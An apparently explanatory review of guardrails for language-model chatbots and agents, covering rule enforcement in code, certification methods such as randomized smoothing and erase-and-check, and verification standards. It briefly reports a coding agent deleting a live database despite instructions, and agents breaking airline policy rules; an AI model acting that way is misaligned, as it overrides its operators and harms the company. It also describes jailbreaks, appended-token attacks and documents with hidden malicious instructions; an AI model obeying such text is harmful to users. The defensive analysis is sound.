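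The 74% figure is probably too high for most applications. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, and only five had general rules precise enough to check. They drew two of their three policies from those five and had language models write the medical one. Violation rates also depend on the model. GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of the airline tasks and GPT-5 did in 20%, and newer models would probably do better.

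The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Under one policy, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that code could enforce a cruder version by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing.

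Toxicity, fairness and hallucination, which dominate Dong and colleagues' list of requirements, are mostly hard to state as explicit rules. The study therefore strongly supports explicit rules about an agent's actions, but gives much weaker support for rules about a chatbot's wording.

It also suggests using code where an exact rule can be written and learned classifiers where one can't, rather than giving common cases to learned components and rare ones to rules. Attempts to cancel a flight that has already departed may be common, but code should still block them because the rule is exact. Unforeseen dangers are rare, but a learned classifier might detect them when no rule covers them. Baracaldo likewise recommends strict enforcement for concrete policies and learned methods for vague ones, such as avoiding flattery. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite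 clear instructions to change nothing. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented this.

### Translating policy into logic

A logical system can't use even a precise policy until someone translates it into formal rules. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by writing the code by hand. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial guardrail, use a language model instead. According to Amazon engineer Brooker (2025), the model extracts facts and rules from ordinary language and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once.

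Suppose a company grants parental leave after 12 months' service, and its chatbot tells an employee with eight months' service that they qualify. The language model extracts the rule, the employee's length of service and the chatbot's claim. The solver finds that the three cannot all be true, so the guardrail can reject the answer. This is a clear case of Type 3 because a learned component and a symbolic one perform separate tasks.

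Brooker argued in August 2025 that language models could not reason this precisely on their own. That argument is weaker now that models reason much better, but a solver still has the advantage of giving a justification anyone can check. The justification covers only the step from extracted facts to conclusion, so if the model misreads the start date and extracts 18 months, the solver's answer will be wrong even though its logic is valid.

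Social norms are difficult to write as explicit rules in the first place. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the examples "be empathetic" and "do not escalate conflict". A developer has to turn these into criteria that a program can evaluate during a conversation, and any exact version is likely to leave out much of what people mean by them.

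### Harm that builds up over several steps

A check on one message or action can also miss harm that comes from a sequence. An agent might have permission to read a patient's record and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the record. Symbolic methods can prevent this kind of harm if somebody has foreseen it. Information-flow control tracks where confidential data goes and can stop the email, and a rule written in temporal logic can block every tool except login until the user has logged in.

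Only five of Hong and colleagues' 93 enforceable requirements needed either method, all in the medical policy. That count may understate the problem, because policy authors can easily overlook harm that arises from a combination of permitted steps. ShieldAgent, which takes the agent's earlier actions into account, was more than 91% accurate on the long-term risks in its own benchmark under both kinds of attack its developers tried.

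Guardrails are harder to design for conversations. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a mental-health chatbot may fail to recommend professional help when signs of self-harm build up over several turns. They propose a second model that monitors the whole interaction and can filter, regenerate or redirect the first model's replies. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, but they concede that it offers no absolute guarantee, partly because social norms are hard to state.

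### The case for Type 6

All of these systems keep explicit rules outside the network or rely on a second model, so none of them is Type 6 in Lamb and colleagues' sense. Their results show that developers can make progress without Type 6, though not that Type 6 would fail.

Dong and colleagues suggest Type 6 to deal with "the tension between effective learning and sound reasoning". Lamb and colleagues, whom they cite, use almost the same words, but conclude that in practice the tension may call for a more hybrid approach, Types 3 to 5, and regard Type 6 as highly relevant to theory.

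Pointer Networks are an odd template for a guardrail. Given a set of cities, such a network outputs probabilities for which to visit next, and a search procedure uses them to build a short route. A developer can't directly edit the network to add an exception to a privacy rule. Dong and colleagues want symbolic components partly because people can interpret them, and moving the reasoning into a network would lose much of that interpretability.

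A looser reading of Type 6 is more promising. Kautz labels Type 2 "Symbolic[Neuro]", meaning a symbolic program with a network inside it, and Type 6 "Neuro[Symbolic]", which could be read to include a language model that calls a logical solver when it needs one. Kautz's recent work is in this area. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes research on giving language models formal reasoning tools and lists a 2025 article by Kautz called "Tools Are All You Need". But a guardrail built this way would have a new weakness, because the language model could fail to call the solver. For a rule that must always hold, ordinary code that runs the check every time is safer.

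## Testing and certifying a guardrail

Once a team has built a guardrail, it has to find out whether the guardrail works. Dong and colleagues call for "rigorous verification and testing", which could mean any of these:

- Testing: the team runs the guardrail on example inputs and counts the mistakes. The result covers only those examples.
- Statistical certification: the team uses a random sample to calculate a limit on the error rate. The limit holds with a stated confidence, for inputs of the same kind.
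- Deterministic proof: the team shows mathematically that a certain error cannot occur for any input in a defined set.

Dong and colleagues mainly call for testing and statistical certification. They also cite deterministic bounds as a possible way to score guardrails, and ideally they want a provable guarantee against every attack that changes an input by no more than a set amount.

### Why testing may not be enough

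Dong and colleagues argue that a defence that works against known attacks remains vulnerable to stronger ones, so attackers and defenders could keep outdoing each other indefinitely. For example, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later defeated most of the many training methods proposed to protect image classifiers from tiny malicious changes to a picture.

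The main alternative to a guarantee is red-teaming, in which people try to break the guardrail. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic data based on written rules, were tested this way for thousands of hours. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call these filters the state of the art against jailbreaks, but object that the safety claims rest on red-teaming alone, which cannot show that attacks nobody tried would also fail.

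Red-teamers can reword, translate or disguise a request however they like. If a filter withstands thousands of hours of red-teaming, that is evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. The certificates researchers have produced so far provide little evidence of that kind.

### Randomized smoothing

Dong and colleagues' main example of statistical certification is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues applied to image classifiers. It works as follows:

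1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose there are two labels and the winning one has probability p. If an attacker alters the picture by a distance d, the noisy copies shift by d as well, but most of them still fall where the old ones did. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case the winning label's probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label can change only when this reaches one half, so it is safe against any alteration smaller than

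R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from the noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.

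### Certificates for text

This kind of distance doesn't work for language. A message consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise can't be added to them directly. A developer could add noise to the vectors that represent the words, but the distance between vectors isn't a reliable measure of difference in meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the trick to opening a door without its key?" share few words but ask for nearly the same thing, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A radius of 0.64 therefore gives no assurance against paraphrase.

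Certificates for text measure the size of a change by the number of words or tokens changed. The method in *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words at random, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes a vote over the results. This can certify that a decision will stay the same when a few words are changed. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes smoothing by random replacement or masking.

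*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a guardrail with a guarantee against attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request. The guardrail, erase-and-check, runs a filter on the whole prompt, then deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set number, and runs the filter again after each deletion. It blocks the prompt if the filter judges any version harmful. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer to the end and the guardrail deletes up to 20, one of the versions is the original request, so the guardrail will block the prompt if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

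The certificate is easy to calculate because the guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts under attack is at least the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, that lower limit was 92%, and the guardrail correctly labelled 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens.

The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. To cover three scattered tokens in a prompt of 100, the guardrail would have to check 166,750 shortened versions. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests.

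### Proofs about a classifier

Kezins and colleagues worked inside the classifier to avoid measuring distances between texts. They trained three toxicity classifiers and ran 10,000 harmful texts through each, recording the vector the network computes just before its final score. They drew boxes around these vectors. The final score is a weighted sum passed through an increasing function, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner, which they could find directly. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every text whose vector falls in the box.

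No classifier passed, which Kezins and colleagues take as proof of safety holes. The result is less informative than it seems, because some of the harmful texts they used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all the texts contains those misses, so it had to fail, and an ordinary test would also have found them.

They also fitted normal distributions to the vectors and calculated that the classifier based on GPT-2 would catch 90% of the modelled harm, the one based on Llama-3.1-8B 80%, and the one based on BERT 55%. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but on the test set it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts instead of 6. All these results concern only the classifier's last step, so they don't guarantee that the network turns a new harmful text into a vector near the old ones.

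### Certifying an error rate

A team can certify a guardrail's error rate without knowing how the guardrail works. Suppose the team draws 3,000 harmful messages at random from those its chatbot receives, and the guardrail catches them all. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

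The limit applies only if future harmful messages come from the same distribution. An attacker who finds one message that gets through can keep sending it. Even without learning from failed attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of calculation to build a guardrail from a general language model. The operator chooses the highest acceptable miss rate. A language model writes different versions of the guardrail's instructions, and the system uses held-out labelled attacks to calculate an upper limit on each version's miss rate. From the versions whose limit is low enough, the system picks the one that lets through the largest share of harmless inputs. Trying many versions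 increases the risk that one qualifies by luck, so the calculation sets a stricter standard for each.

These are the results for their adaptive method, CRISP, with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, on a dataset of documents with hidden malicious instructions:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None set (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |
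| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

The certificates hold with 90% confidence. The improvement over the original instructions is large, but a bank could hardly accept the remaining error rates. Even the strictest certificate allows one miss in ten, and the guardrail that met it blocked 22% of harmless inputs.

Jawad and colleagues also gave a simulated attacker up to 100 tries per example. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge and a 10% limit, the attacker succeeded in no more than 7% of cases, compared with about 80% against instructions from GEPA, an ordinary prompt optimiser. This is encouraging, but they state that the certificate doesn't cover a different mix of attacks, a change of judge model or adaptive attackers such as this one.

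A certificate also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method for calculating an upper limit on the risk of a language model's outputs, but the guardrail model scores that risk. If the guardrail doesn't detect a kind of harm, the certified risk will be too low. Dong and colleagues rightly say that developers need a metric for toxicity before they can certify anything about it.

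### The verification scale

To compare methods of verification, Dong and colleagues use a scale from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In plainer words, its levels are these:

| Level | What the developer has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
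| 5 | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dong and colleagues put commonly used attacks at level 1, some testing methods at level 5 or 6, and sampling methods with guarantees, including randomized smoothing, between 7 and 9. Level 1 is too low for many attacks, since Dalrymple and colleagues describe level 4 as a form of automated red-teaming. Only improvised attacks belong at level 1. The range from 7 to 9 combines levels that differ in an important way. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, and a developer who stops a level 7 search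 after a week doesn't know how much it has missed. A limit on the failure rate that holds with 95% confidence doesn't quite fit level 9, since the true rate may exceed it.

The scale also measures only the strength of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues have a separate scale, from 0 to 7, for how well a developer has specified what "safe" means. Level 2 covers rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box model, as Llama Guard's categories are. Randomized smoothing could prove that such a classifier's label is stable, but the label might still be wrong.

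### A limit on perfect guardrails

Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) that some policies cannot be enforced perfectly. They consider a language model that could output any finite text, and a policy that defines exactly which texts it forbids. A program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a text breaks it. If such an algorithm exists, the guardrail can run it. Conversely, a perfect guardrail would itself provide such an algorithm.

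An algorithm can always decide whether a text violates a ban on a list of phrases, but no algorithm can always decide whether a program violates a ban on ever deleting a user's files. Suppose a program does nothing but calculate, and we add a command to delete the files when it finishes. A perfect guardrail would block the new program exactly when the original eventually finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes. For such a policy, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

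Amer and colleagues are careful about what this doesn't show:

- It sets no minimum on the average error rate, because the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that hardly ever occur.
- If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guardrail exists in principle, though it may be hard to find or run.
- A monitor that sees every action of a program, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions.

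Commercial models limit the length of their outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out a perfect guardrail for them. Vague policies are probably a bigger obstacle in practice, since people disagree about toxicity even in short texts. The point about monitors supports the use of ordinary code to control agents' actions, as in Hong and colleagues' airline example.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement about meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary. Dong and colleagues want something similar from statistical certification, but they don't ask developers to specify the adversary as explicitly.

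### The V-model and safety standards

For the development process as a whole, Dong and colleagues suggest the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a matching test. A hospital might use it like this for a chatbot that answers patients' questions:

| Design stage | Decision | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No patient may see another patient's data | Staff and patients try the finished chatbot |
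| System design | Code checks access to records, and a classifier checks replies | The team runs whole conversations through both |
| Component design | The classifier must catch 99% of replies that contain another patient's data | The team runs the classifier alone on labelled replies |

The car standard ISO 26262 and the aircraft standard DO-178C call for developers to trace each requirement through the design to a test. Doing the same would help guardrail developers, because a good component doesn't guarantee a safe system.

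Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, provide evidence of this. They tested guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action and send the action back for revision if the prediction looks dangerous. These are the scores out of 100 on digital office tasks, without and with the guardrail:

| Agent's model | Safety, without | Safety, with | Task completion, without | Task completion, with |
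|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but the guardrail used about six times as many tokens. The share of simulated household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini and fell for the other three models. When the agent received the prediction only as advice, safety scores on the office tasks fell for two of the four models.

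Zhao and colleagues also found that some safety gains persisted when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. Perhaps having to reconsider helps an agent even when the warning is wrong. Testing the predictor alone could not have revealed this, so the team has to test the whole agent too.

The analogy with cars and aircraft is weaker in other respects. A braking system receives measurements such as speed and pressure, which have known ranges, while a chatbot accepts any text in any language. DO-178C also requires tests to exercise the software's code thoroughly, but this is little help with a neural network. The network performs almost the same arithmetic on every input, so one test can run nearly all the code without revealing how the network treats other messages.

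Guardrails are also hard to certify because people who write jailbreaks study the filter and change their methods. A failure rate measured last month may therefore be lower than today's, even if the software hasn't changed.

Companies replace language models far more often than manufacturers redesign braking systems, so the software often changes. NVIDIA's tests of NeMo showed that changing the model alone can roughly halve the share of exactly correct labels. A team should therefore treat every new model as a new component and repeat the tests that depend on it. The V-model helps because it records which tests those are.

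### Safety arguments

Dong and colleagues also want a safety argument, a structured case that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They expect it to organise the evidence and help developers explain it to the people affected. For the hospital chatbot, the main claim might be that patients will almost never see one another's data. The evidence could include a review of the access code, a test on 3,000 sampled replies and a report from red-teamers. The argument would also list assumptions, for example that the model hasn't changed since the tests and that real conversations resemble the sampled ones.

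Writing this down lets people challenge it. A reviewer would notice that the 3,000 replies came from ordinary conversations and so don't support any claim about determined attackers. The hospital could then commission more red-teaming, or remove the chatbot's access to other patients' records so that less depends on the classifier.

Amer and colleagues propose three questions that would suit such a review: what exactly the developer is assuring, what harm the restrictions might do, and who can question and repair the system. A certificate for missed attacks doesn't cover the harm from restrictions, so the hospital would also need to know how often the guardrail refuses patients who ask about their own medication.
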